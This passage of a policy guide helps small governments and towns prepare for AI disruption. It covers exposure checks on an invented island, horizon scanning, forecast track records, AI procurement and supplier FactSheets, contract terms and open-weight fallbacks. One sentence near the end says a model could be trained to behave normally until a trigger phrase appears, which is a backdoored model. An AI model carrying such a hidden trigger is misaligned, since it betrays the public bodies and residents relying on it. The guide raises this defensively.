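Gandhi and colleagues' trial on Australia shows why a country should look beyond its rankings. Australia is in the top tier of the Global Cybersecurity Index, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, but only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5% had suffered cyberattacks, compared with an average of about 20% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They concluded that Australia could improve its government security, cyber workforce, medical stockpiles and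 checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

The trial could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because it had no baseline for comparison. It also covered only cyber, chemical and biological attacks, while the paper's clearest examples of Australia's dependence on foreign technology were not attacks of these kinds. In 2021 Facebook blocked Australian news for eight days and disrupted public health messages during the pandemic. In July 2024 a faulty update from the US security company CrowdStrike hit banks, airlines and police, and cost the country more than A$1 billion.

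A town or a charity can avoid both problems. Gandhi and colleagues say their approach could suit regions, cities or sectors, and a single organisation can add supplier failures and job losses to its own list. It also has a natural baseline in how long people can go without a service before they come to serious harm.

### An exposure check in four weeks

In the first week, staff make four lists: vital services, suppliers, main employers and sources of revenue. They can find suppliers in the past year's invoices, employers in tax or social insurance records, and revenue sources in the budget. Free tools don't appear in invoices, so managers should ask staff which AI tools they use and promise not to punish anyone for their answer. They should also ask suppliers whether recent updates added AI features.

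Unions and NGOs need slightly different lists. A union can list its members' workplaces and occupations instead of the main employers, and dues instead of taxes. An NGO can list its donors, its client database and the public services its clients rely on. A municipality without access to tax records can ask the local chamber of commerce which employers are largest.

In the second week, the people who run each service score it from 1 to 3 for exposure and for coping capacity, using the scale below, and write down the fact each score is based on.

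| Mark | Exposure | Coping capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience | No fallback, or one that nobody has tried |
| 2 | Serious harm to one group, or a loss that staff can make good within weeks | A fallback that works, but only briefly or for some people |
| 3 | Danger to health, lost income for many people, or a cost above 1% of the yearly budget | A fallback that staff have tried in the past year and can keep up until the service returns |

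In the third week, staff look for suppliers, buildings and people that appear in more than one entry, and ask someone who did not set the marks to challenge them. In the fourth week, the minister, mayor or director signs the list, names a person to lead on each of the worst entries and sets a date for the next check. Staff should also note what they could change within a year, such as a contract due for renewal, because adaptive capacity includes the ability to make such changes.

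The two marks should stay side by side, because adding them would hide the difference between a dangerous failure that staff have rehearsed and a minor one they have never thought about.

### The check on an invented island

Suppose an island has 100,000 people and 45,000 workers, 1,500 of them in call centres. Its government has a budget of $300 million a year and can spend $1 million of it on preparation. It employs three IT security staff, and one foreign supplier runs both its payroll and customs systems.

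A few more assumptions are necessary. Public wages come to $120 million a year and customs duties to $60 million. A call-centre worker earns $12,000, and the state receives 20% of that in taxes and contributions. A laid-off worker would get half pay for six months.

An exposure check for an island with 1,500 call-centre workers might look like this. If the call centres closed, the state would lose $2,400 a year in revenue for each worker, or $3.6 million in all. Paying the workers half their wages for six months would cost $3,000 each, or $4.5 million. The first-year total of $8.1 million is 2.7% of the budget and about eight times what the island spends on preparation. If only half of the jobs went, the cost would still be about four times that spending.

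| Entry | What could happen | Exposure | Coping capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public payroll | $10 million in wages goes unpaid each month | 3 | 1: there is no other way to pay staff |
| Customs | Food and medicine wait at the port, and $5 million a month in duties arrives late | 3 | 2: officers cleared ships on paper for two days after a storm |
| Call centres | 1,500 people lose their jobs | 3 | 1: no income support scheme is ready |
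| Hospital records | Doctors treat patients without their histories | 3 | 3: wards practise every month with printed summaries |
| Tax office chatbot | Callers wait longer | 1 | 3: clerks can answer the telephone |

Payroll and the call centres come out worst, but the third week's work shows that one bankruptcy or cyberattack at the foreign supplier could stop payroll and customs together. The treasury might then have to find $10 million for wages in a month when $5 million in duties was late. The customs officers' two days on paper would help little if the supplier never resumed service.

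The island's three security staff are the main defence for every digital service in the table, but they can only work on one emergency at a time. Together they work about 120 hours a week, too few to keep even one person on duty for all 168 hours. A single attack on several systems would leave the island less able to cope than its separate marks suggest.

The call centres employ only 3.3% of the island's workers, below the 4.5% of jobs that the World Bank puts at risk in poorer countries on average. Officials should find out which clients the centres serve. If they all work for the same foreign bank, one decision abroad could end all 1,500 jobs, and the island's preparation money would not cover the support.

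The marks do not show how likely each event is or which measure is the best value, since a large exposure may be expensive to reduce and a smaller one cheap. Payroll exposure is cheap to reduce, because a treasury that keeps its own copy of each month's payment file can ask its bank to repeat last month's wages and correct any errors later.

The payroll entry can include three things Bhutan's strategy lacks: a person in charge, a spending limit and a trigger for action. For example, the head of the treasury takes charge and may spend up to $50,000 without asking the cabinet. If the supplier has not delivered the payment file by noon two days before payday, the treasury sends the bank last month's file.

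## Following AI developments with very few staff

The island treasury's rule for a late payment file works only if somebody checks two days before payday that the file has arrived. Most early signs of AI disruption are harder to notice because they appear in other people's documents, such as a test report, a supplier's update notice or a foreign bank's plans for its call centres. Horizon scanning is the regular, organised search for early signs of change that may require a decision. A town or charity may have only a few hours of one person's week for it.

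### From a sign to a decision

Scanning starts with a question that will inform a decision. "How will AI affect us?" is too broad, because almost any news story bears on it. The invented island has 1,500 call-centre workers and no income support scheme, so it could ask what evidence would show that the labour ministry should start preparing one. The other questions come from the worst entries in an exposure check.

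An officer then gathers signs. *Models of Horizon Scanning*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, describes two common methods, desk research and small groups of experts who share what they have noticed. The OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* adds less conventional sources, including patents and forecasts pooled from many people. On the island, job adverts and a phone call to a call-centre manager will probably be more useful than a patent search. The officer logs each sign with its date, its source and a sentence on what happened.

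The officer should filter out most of the log. For example, the officer can discard a start-up's claim that its voice software will end call centres, because the firm is selling the software and the claim has no particular bearing on the island. The officer should keep a notice that the island's largest client is trying out such software. Before passing on any entry, the officer opens the original document, because a news story may leave out an important condition, such as whether the testers had switched off a model's safeguards.

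Two or three people who know the work should help the officer judge what a sign means. They can draw a futures wheel, one of the techniques in the OECD's method. They write the event in the middle of a sheet, put its direct effects around it, and then add the effects of those effects. If the client accounts for 400 of the jobs, the first ring would include $960,000 a year in lost state revenue and $1.2 million in half pay for six months. The next might include unpaid rents and closed shops. They can also use cross-impact analysis, another of the OECD's techniques, to consider whether one event would make others more likely or more damaging.

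Finally, the officer hands the matter to someone with the authority to act. One page is enough if it contains the sign, its likely effects, a yes-or-no question for the minister, and a date for the answer.

The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises run from 2020 to 2025 by government units, international initiatives and other bodies. It describes advances in method, including analysis with AI, but finds that early signs remain difficult to interpret, and it calls for robust standards and international cooperation. A small office should therefore save most of its time for judging signs, which is harder to delegate than collecting them. The review serves science and technology policy and singles out advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, so a housing office will find little in it about benefits software, but the office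 does not have to repeat the worldwide search. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, which fed into the review, collects 64 recent, publicly available scans.

### A central unit, a committee or one officer

Governments have organised scanning in different ways. Singapore has a central unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, whose *Who We Are* describes it as a think tank inside the Prime Minister's Office. A Singapore Government Directory entry that predates the current head lists 12 people in its futures team. Finland gave the task to a parliamentary committee, which *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) studied through 14 interviews. A small administration could instead ask one officer to spend four hours a week on scanning, a tenth of a post. The table assumes that a full post on the island costs $30,000 a year.

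| Set-up | Staff | Yearly cost | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore | 12 people, six of them analysts | No figure in its public profile | Strategy Group of the Prime Minister's Office |
| Committee for the Future, Finland | 17 members of parliament and four clerks | About €70,000 for research, plus salaries | Parliament, outside ordinary law-making |
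| Part-time officer, invented island | A tenth of a post | $3,000 | Office of the minister, mayor or director |

Singapore's futures work began in the late 1980s as an experiment in the defence ministry. The centre dates from 2009 and looks for issues that the rest of the government may be overlooking. The last step of its scenario method is to watch for early signs that one of the imagined futures is arriving. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI) says the centre plays a key role in strategy across the whole government but gives no example of a decision that the centre changed. The centre may well have such influence, since the official who directs the futures team also directs strategic planning for the whole government, but its position doesn't show what it has achieved. A team of 12 would be four times the size of the island's IT security staff.

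The evidence from Finland is better but more mixed. Parliament set up the committee in 1993, during a severe recession that the country had been unprepared for, and made it permanent in 2000 by 96 votes to 73. Its main official task is to respond to a report on the future that each government must publish once per term. It can attach resolutions to its response, and if parliament approves them, the government must report every year on what it has done about them. A resolution stays in force, even after an election, until the committee drops it. The committee does not examine bills or budgets.

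Koskimaa and Raunio found that this rarely had direct influence. The resolutions are often too general to monitor, and the committee's answer usually reaches parliament at the end of the term, when members are busy with other things. Between 2000 and 2018 the committee sent 82 statements to other committees, only one of them on legislation. It also published 76 reports, more than a third of them well over 100 pages, which few members had time to read.

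The committee's influence came mostly through its members. Four of the six prime ministers appointed between 2000 and the study had served on it, and one of them, Jyrki Katainen, said that it had significantly affected his priorities. Ambitious politicians might have risen anyway, so their membership alone is weak evidence of the committee's influence. That influence can also be traced in a few cases. According to the committee's own account in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, the government programme adopted almost all of one of its reports on the information society.

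Several other parliaments have since set up such committees, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025) finds that their roles and impact vary widely. Lithuania's committee is more involved in law-making than Finland's. In September 2026 it examined the bill implementing the EU's AI Act and sent proposals to the committee in charge, according to ELTA's *Ateities komitetas* (2026).

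The arguments for a part-time officer are that the role costs little and is close to the decision, but no measured results support it. Free guidance is available, such as the Australian toolkit, with checklists, in OECD OPSI's *Introduction to horizon scanning in the public sector* (2014). The work stops when the officer falls ill, leaves or has to deal with an emergency, so a second person should know the log and the contacts. New Zealand has another way to do without a central unit. Its law requires each department to publish a briefing on long-term trends and risks at least every three years, independently of ministers, according to Sustainable Governance Indicators, a comparison of governments by Germany's Bertelsmann foundation. For AI, a three-year interval would be far too long.

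### Four hours a week

The officer can spend the first hour on new publications, most of which arrive by email from the organisations below, and the second calling people inside the organisation and nearby, such as the IT lead, a union representative or a bank's fraud desk. The other two hours are for filtering the log, comparing the signposts with their triggers and writing to anyone who has to act. Four hours a week comes to 184 hours over a 46-week working year, and the officer can skip some weekly sessions to make time for a long report.

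Seven free sources cover most of what a small office needs from outside. The UN's scientific panel and the *International AI Safety Report* review the evidence as a whole. AISI and METR, an American non-profit known for measuring the length of tasks AI can complete, both test models. Epoch AI, also a non-profit, tracks test scores, computing power and company revenue. When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and known weaknesses. The OECD's incidents monitor collects news reports of harm that involves AI.

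| Source | What a non-specialist can learn | What it cannot show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Where experts from every region agree and disagree | This month's changes; the first full report is due in 2027 | UN body; its launch announcement names no funder |
| *International AI Safety Report* | How strong the evidence is for each major risk | Local effects, or events since the last edition | The UK government provides the secretariat |
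| AISI | What a model could do for an attacker | How often criminals actually do it | The UK government |
| METR | How fast AI is moving on to longer tasks | Whether AI can do a particular clerk's job | Donors; it takes no fees from AI companies for evaluations |
| Epoch AI | Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down | Whether a high score means useful work | Donors and commissions; OpenAI paid for its FrontierMath test |
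| System cards | Which weaknesses a developer admits | What the developer left out | The developer |
| OECD incidents monitor | What kinds of harm are reaching the news | Harm that no journalist covered | The OECD, and so mainly its member governments |

A non-specialist can usually stop at the summary. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, mostly for software work, and reports a model's horizon at a stated success rate. A model with a three-hour horizon at 80% still fails about one in five tasks of that length. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the report and the panel is weaker confirmation than it looks. With every source, the officer has to ask whether the news would change a line in the exposure check, and in most weeks it will not.

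### How the forecasts fared

An office that plans for the date when experts expect an AI ability to arrive, instead of watching developments, may prepare too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, and found that most underestimated the pace of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was.

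AI exceeded some forecasts by a wide margin. Todd had expected it to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that AI would complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate, as measured by METR, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

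Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In Todd's judgement, AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to expect in six to 18 months what they promised in six. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, their own 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%.

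Forecasts of AI progress one year ahead can be accurate for one skill and far off for another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but AI reached 82%. A town that relied on these forecasts would have underestimated AI's hacking ability, which matters more to it than mathematics.

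Forecasters also don't reliably know how unsure they should be. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

Even with a correct forecast of what AI can do, planners could not tell when a local shock would come. Most forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected no large effect on total output and employment by now. Firms and criminals take time to use a new ability, and the delay differs from place to place. If the island had planned to be ready by December 2026 for AI that can do three-hour tasks, it would have been ready eight months after the technology arrived. Its own call centres might have been affected a month before that date, or not until years after it. The island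 does better to watch signposts and act when they reach their triggers than to plan for a fixed date.

### Five signposts for the island

A good signpost is a fact that someone already records or can find out with one phone call. The island's officials could agree on such signposts.

| Signpost | Trigger | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre jobs in the monthly social insurance records | 75 fewer than three months earlier | Head of the labour ministry | Draft income support rules within four weeks; ask the centres when their client contracts end |
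| Reliability of the payroll and customs supplier | Two late files or outages in three months | Head of the treasury | Demand a full copy of the data; run one payroll from the treasury's own file |
| AISI's tests of hacking skill | An open-weight model gets through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network | Head of IT security | Cut the deadline for installing security updates from 30 days to seven |
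| Reports to banks and police of messages posing as the government | Twice the usual monthly number | Police fraud officer | Issue radio and text warnings the same day |
| AI features in software for services with an exposure mark of 3 | One supplier notice | Manager of the service | Keep the feature off until staff have tested it on past cases |

Four of the five signposts are local. The AISI signpost refers to open-weight models because criminals can remove their safeguards, so laboratory results for these models are a better guide to what attackers will soon have. None of the signposts is a general test score. The FrontierMath score, for example, is already 94% and has almost no room left to rise, so it would be useless as a signpost. The officer should review the list every three months and replace any signpost that can no longer change.

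The trigger of 75 jobs is 5% of the call-centre workforce. If the centres cut all 1,500 jobs evenly over a year, they would lose 125 a month, and the first month's records would set off the trigger with 11 months left. If a client ended its contract at a month's notice, the records would show the loss only after it had happened, so the action includes asking when contracts end. A supplier can also go bankrupt overnight without ever having delivered a file late, and in that case only a fallback helps.

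Triggers will sometimes give false alarms, for example when a centre closes for renovation, so the first action should take little work and be easy to reverse. Drafting rules takes the labour ministry some staff time, whereas paying benefits could cost millions. The ministry can set a second trigger, such as 300 lost jobs, for asking the cabinet to release money.

### Letting AI do the reading

AI tools can search, translate and summarise far more than one officer can read, and administrations that work in a small language gain most from the translation. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) describes AI tools as creative or analytical partners in designing scenarios. It also lists gaps in technical skills and concerns about reliability and transparency as barriers to using them.

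Suppose that 500 articles a week mention AI and five of them matter to the island. A tool that finds 90% of the important articles and wrongly selects 4% of the rest would pass on about 24, of which four or five matter. The officer would read 24 articles instead of 500, but the tool would miss about one important article every two weeks, and nobody would notice. Phone calls and direct subscriptions to the main sources reduce this risk because they do not pass through the tool.

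Summaries need a different check because a model can add claims that are not in the document. The officer should compare each claim with the original before passing it to a decision-maker, which takes minutes for the few items left after filtering. The exposure check should stay out of public chatbots because it lists the island's most essential services and those with no fallback, which would be very useful to an attacker.

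### Reports that nobody acts on

Scanning most often fails because it ends with a report. Cuhls (2019) argues in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that scanning is only one part of foresight and has to connect with the work of interpreting what it finds. Finland has had this problem for decades, even though its parliament's Committee for the Future is the best-known institution of its kind. Lotta Hamari, a committee member, said in October 2026 that its reports often receive little attention, according to Demokraatti's *Eduskunnan tulevaisuusvaliokunta julkaisi äänikirjan lasten ja nuorten digiarjesta* (2026). The committee had just released one of them as an audiobook to reach new audiences.

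An audiobook may reach more people, but it does not require anyone to make a decision. The Finnish government's foresight unit, which is separate from the committee, has a similar weakness. Sustainable Governance Indicators gives Finland nine points out of ten for foresight capacity, but describes the unit's effect on ministries as unclear and its meetings with them as sporadic at best.

The useful part of the Finnish model for a small office is that resolutions stay open until somebody closes them. The island's officer can keep one list of unanswered questions, each with an owner and a date, and put it on the cabinet's agenda every month. If the labour minister decides not to prepare income support, the officer records the refusal, the reason and the date, and asks again when the next trigger is reached. The officer can also follow the example of Estonia's parliamentary Foresight Centre,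 which checks its old scenarios against what later happened.

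## Buying AI systems and being able to leave them

A small administration has the most control over an AI system before it signs the contract. Few can build their own. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), which draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, found that five of the cities lacked the capacity to do so. Officials therefore settle many questions about AI when they buy software or accept an update, much as UNDP found in its country studies.

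Many of these purchases escape review. City rules often let employees buy anything under a set price without a tender, and free tools need no payment at all. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. These limits don't account for possible harm. For example, a free transcription tool can pass residents' information to a company that uses it to improve its models. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. When it does, as with small purchases and free tools, it usually accepts the terms as they stand. Vendors also add AI to software that a city already pays for, and staff in several cities struggled to switch off new AI features in their office programs.

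*How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) puts the average length of US state AI contracts at seven years. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were standard legal text. Only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity, and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency signed a $47 million contract for a system with automated fraud detection, which wrongly accused more than 34,000 people over the next two years. The contract had no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits, and neither did the $78 million contract for the replacement system. A compulsory test on past claims would probably have exposed the failure early, though better clauses might not have prevented it.

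### Starting with the need

Suppose a town of 40,000 people receives 3,000 housing-benefit claims a year and takes five weeks to decide each one. A supplier offers an AI system that reads claims and recommends decisions. Before discussing the product, town officials should write down the problem (five weeks is too long) and the target (three weeks). They may then find a remedy that needs no AI, such as a shorter form or a text message asking for missing payslips.

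If they still want the system, they need to decide how closely to examine it. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) rates risk mainly by how severe the harm could be and whether the people affected can opt out. Families cannot choose another benefits office and could lose their homes if they are wrongly refused, so this purchase needs a full review. A tool that recommends videos on the town's website may not need one.

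### The GovAI Coalition and its templates

In 2023, staff at the city of San José, California, asked the city's suppliers how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were hesitant to answer. Staff in other agencies had the same experience, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The coalition grew out of this problem, and about 50 agencies came to its first meeting that November.

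Four months later the GovAI Coalition published free templates that any public body could adapt. Its *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes an AI policy, contract terms, an incident response plan and the AI FactSheet, which is a list of questions for suppliers. Five San José employees coordinated the work. For agencies without specialists, the coalition's *How to start governing & using AI* recommends naming people to handle cybersecurity, law, purchasing and technology, plus someone willing to become the AI expert. One person can fill several roles.

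The GovAI Coalition grew from more than 150 member agencies in March 2024 to over 850 by August 2025. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 individual members from at least 900 agencies, including some in Canada, Britain and Spain. It has also opened an online hub where agencies can find AI contracts to share (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*).

That month San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change. The city expected federal nonprofit status to take about nine months (Macasero, *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*). Independence should make the coalition less vulnerable to cuts in San José, which faced a $56 million budget deficit. But the coalition plans to raise money from private sponsors, who may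 sell AI to its members. Its procurement committee excludes suppliers, a rule worth keeping once the coalition takes sponsors' money.

### What suppliers left out

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* contains 23 open-ended questions on topics such as purpose, training data, accuracy, bias and updates. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined how well it works by analysing 39 sheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025 and interviewing nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. The coalition had hoped for 200 completed sheets by March 2025.

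Two researchers scored each sheet from 1 to 3 on four subjects, using a published transparency scale. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for and where it should not be used, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top mark for this. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Another ten named the type of data, such as old permit files, but rarely the places or people it came from. On governance, many suppliers left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that the work was still in progress.

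Performance matters most to a buyer, yet 21 of the 39 sheets contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the supplier named a measure but gave no number. Some of the other sheets gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, without describing the test. No supplier reported a result on a publicly available dataset. Several offered business figures instead, including a 70% to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports.

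The interviews explain much of this. Suppliers treated the sheets as advertising because the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable registry. They also feared that competitors would read their answers there or obtain them through public records requests. Some suppliers could not have answered fully because they had built their product on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Some buyers wanted little technical detail, including a city finance specialist who cared how a product solved the problem rather than how it worked.

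Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and suggest that governments tell one another how their purchases turned out. They advise buyers to use the answers to start a conversation, and to add independent audits, pilots and tests. They did not test whether this combination works better than the sheets alone. The 39 sheets came from suppliers willing to fill them in, so other suppliers may well disclose less.

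The town can follow up each vague answer with a narrower question. If the supplier says its system is 95% accurate, officials can ask how many claims it was tested on, where those claims came from and how often the system was wrong about people with irregular earnings. If the supplier promises human review, they can ask who reviews what. They also need to ask questions that the FactSheet lacks: whose model the product runs on, what happens if that company withdraws it, how soon the town could get all its records back, and whether it can see a sample file now.

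### A trial on the town's own claims

*Legacy Procurement Practices* reports that some cities could not use a system until they had signed for it, and that several employees regretted the contract terms once problems appeared. A town should require a trial before it signs. Chile's national digital agency built a separate test environment to check suppliers' claims before full use, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*. A town can run a simpler test using old files.

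Staff pick 400 claims from last year, 100 of them from households with irregular earnings, and remove the names. An experienced clerk checks that the original decisions were right, because otherwise the system could score well by copying old mistakes. The supplier then runs the claims through the system without seeing the decisions.

| Claims in the trial | Number | Wrong recommendations | Error rate |
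|---|---|---|---|
| Regular earnings | 300 | 10 | 3.3% |
| Irregular earnings | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |

The overall accuracy of 92.5% is close to the supplier's claim, but the system is six times as likely to be wrong about a household with irregular earnings. If these households make a quarter of the 3,000 yearly claims, the town could expect about 150 wrong recommendations for them and 75 for everyone else. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. The town could limit the system to claims from people with regular earnings, let it recommend approvals but never refusals, and give the remaining claims to clerks. It could also decide not to buy the system.

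### Contract terms for a shock

Published templates cover the quality of an AI system better than they cover what happens when the buyer loses it. The contract addendum in the Washington, DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* is among the more detailed. It requires a supplier to stop using an AI system immediately if the city asks, and gives a supplier that does not resolve an incident promptly ten days to put things right.

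The European Commission (2023) published model clauses for public buyers of AI. The clauses don't cover payment or liability because buyers attach them to a main contract that does. Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that an updated, non-binding version followed in March 2025. The table compares such wording with what the town might request.

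| Term | What the town requests | What the templates provide |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | 60 days' written notice, and the old version until the town has repeated its trial | DC government: a revised FactSheet within 30 days of a substantive change |
| Incident reporting | A report within 24 hours of any leak, outage or pattern of errors | DC government: a prompt report, with no fixed deadline |
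| Data return | A full copy every month in a format the town can open, and deletion at the end | DC government: the supplier deletes or returns the data, in no stated format |
| Price limit | A ceiling on the yearly bill and a fixed renewal price | No such limit in the DC government addendum; the European Commission clauses leave payment to the main contract |
| Right to test | A repeat of the trial whenever the town wants one | DC government: free access for audits and a way to monitor accuracy |

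A revised FactSheet 30 days after a change could come too late, since a month of wrong recommendations would affect about 250 claims. The price limit matters because a shock can raise the number of claims. At €12 a claim, the town pays €36,000 a year. If a large local employer closes and claims double, the bill rises to €72,000 just as tax revenue falls. A ceiling of €45,000 would limit the increase to €9,000.

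A town's right to its data is of little use if it cannot use the file it receives. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) calls data portability "largely formal" when formats do not match or the transfer costs too much. The town's copy should include the system's recommendations as well as the claims, so that clerks can finish cases already under way. The California Department of Technology's *GenAI Special Provisions* (2025) provide useful wording that counts both the state's prompts and the resulting output as state data.

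Contracts for ordinary services also need a term on AI use, because a cleaning company or an accountant may start using AI with the town's data. A clause from the California Department of General Services requires contractors to report in writing any generative AI they had not previously disclosed. Australia's model clauses go further and require the buyer's approval, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*.

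### How much a small buyer can demand

A supplier loses little if a town that pays it €36,000 a year goes elsewhere. Suppliers often refused requests even from large cities. *Legacy Procurement Practices* describes suppliers that would not give accuracy figures for different groups of residents or say whether they would train their models on city data. One city that could not reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

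Polsky and Doty (2024), in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI*, argued that cities could overcome this by making the same demands together, because technology companies dislike making a different product for each city and public agencies are an important group of customers. Doty worked for San José. The FactSheet study weakens the argument, since hundreds of agencies had adopted the same questions and more than half the completed sheets still had no performance results. However, the agencies bought separately, so a supplier could leave a field blank and still win the sale.

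Joint contracts put more money behind buyers' demands, but they can also spread poor terms. Kim and Kesari report that, in a collection of more than 600 US state AI contracts, over four in five came through one joint purchasing platform. A town that joins such a contract gets the terms the lead state negotiated, so it should read them before joining and ask the lead state to improve them at renewal.

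A buyer's best leverage is being able to walk away, which requires someone with the authority to refuse a purchase. One city's IT director turned one down because city policy required an AI review and the supplier said basic performance figures were proprietary. Reviewers in other cities lacked that authority, and the purchases went ahead. A mayor can give reviewers that authority without spending anything. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that many US states' new AI leadership posts lack staff, money or authority.

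The town should also limit its demands. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and suggests comparing a ready-made product's standard terms with the buyer's needs. The town can insist on monthly data copies and repeat trials, which cost a supplier little, and give way on the length of notice. A two-year contract protects it better than a long one with good clauses that nobody has time to enforce. The town may also find free help nearby. Quinlan (2026), in *Georgia Technology Authority unveils AI playbook for state’s local governments*, reports that the US state of Georgia has published an AI playbook for cities and counties without AI teams.

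### Reviewing the system and leaving it

Kim and Kesari's rule for renewal is "no test, no renewal". The town can test the system on the same 400 claims each year, along with some recent ones, and stop using its recommendations if the error rate for any group exceeds a limit written into the contract. It should also repeat the trial whenever the supplier changes the model. *The urban right to AI* (2026) recommends treating city AI systems as infrastructure, with regular reviews and conditions for retiring them.

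Leaving an AI system is easiest when the supplier cooperates. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, lists help with termination and transition among the priority contract terms. The town might ask the supplier to keep the service running for 90 days while the town moves off it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, it may have no staff left to do that, and the town could wait a long time in a queue of creditors. The monthly copies would still protect the town because it already has them.

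Bankruptcy can also give residents' data a new owner. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, Futurism reported. According to TechSpot, 42 US state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. A public body can negotiate stronger rights than Character.AI's consumers have. The town's contract should state that the town owns the data and that no new owner may use it without written consent.

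Export rules can interrupt a service even when the supplier is healthy. In October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A town that uses a Chinese model over the internet would see little change, but one that wants to install a restricted model on its own servers might have to wait for a licence or go without. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and its terms could change.

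A buyer can also lose a system when a government or supplier changes its policy. The town's national government may ban a product, as Australia's clauses let public buyers do within a contract. The supplier may also force an update. A sample FactSheet in the DC handbook describes a sound-recognition system whose model changes about once a year, and customers who decline the new version must stop using the system.

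A second supplier helps only if it does not depend on the same model or cloud company as the first. Two benefits products may run on one company's model or cloud, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out, and a single failure would then stop both.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight model offers some protection against all of these losses because its developer cannot revoke it. The town downloads the model's files while they are available, keeps a copy and tests it on the same 400 claims.

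But the model replaces only part of what the town bought. The supplier's product also contains the benefit rules, the screens that clerks use and the links to the payment system, and somebody would have to rebuild these around the new model. If a server costs €20,000 and lasts four years, and a technician on €50,000 spends one day a week keeping it ready, the fallback would also cost €15,000 a year, over 40% of the original fee.

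Security is also uncertain. The town must install security updates itself and has no supplier watching for problems. An attacker or a dishonest developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and a trial on 400 claims would probably miss this hidden behavior. The Australian Government Solicitor names DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as an example of what a buyer might ban. The town can reduce these risks by downloading files only from the original developer and running the model without an internet connection. It should also let the model draft recommendations but not issue payments.

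For housing benefit, the clerks are probably the better fallback. If they decide one claim in ten without the system, and each takes an extra hour, this adds 300 hours of work a year, which costs €9,000 at €30 an hour. The practice keeps their skills fresh and gives the town a regular check on the system's recommendations. If the supplier disappeared, claims would go back to taking about five weeks.

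Open-weight models make more sense as a backup where people cannot take over the work quickly enough. If a clinic lost its AI interpreter, a translation model on a laptop could help a nurse ask about pain or allergies until a human interpreter was available by phone. Staff would need to test the model beforehand in the languages their patients speak.

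## Protecting public systems from cheaper cyberattacks

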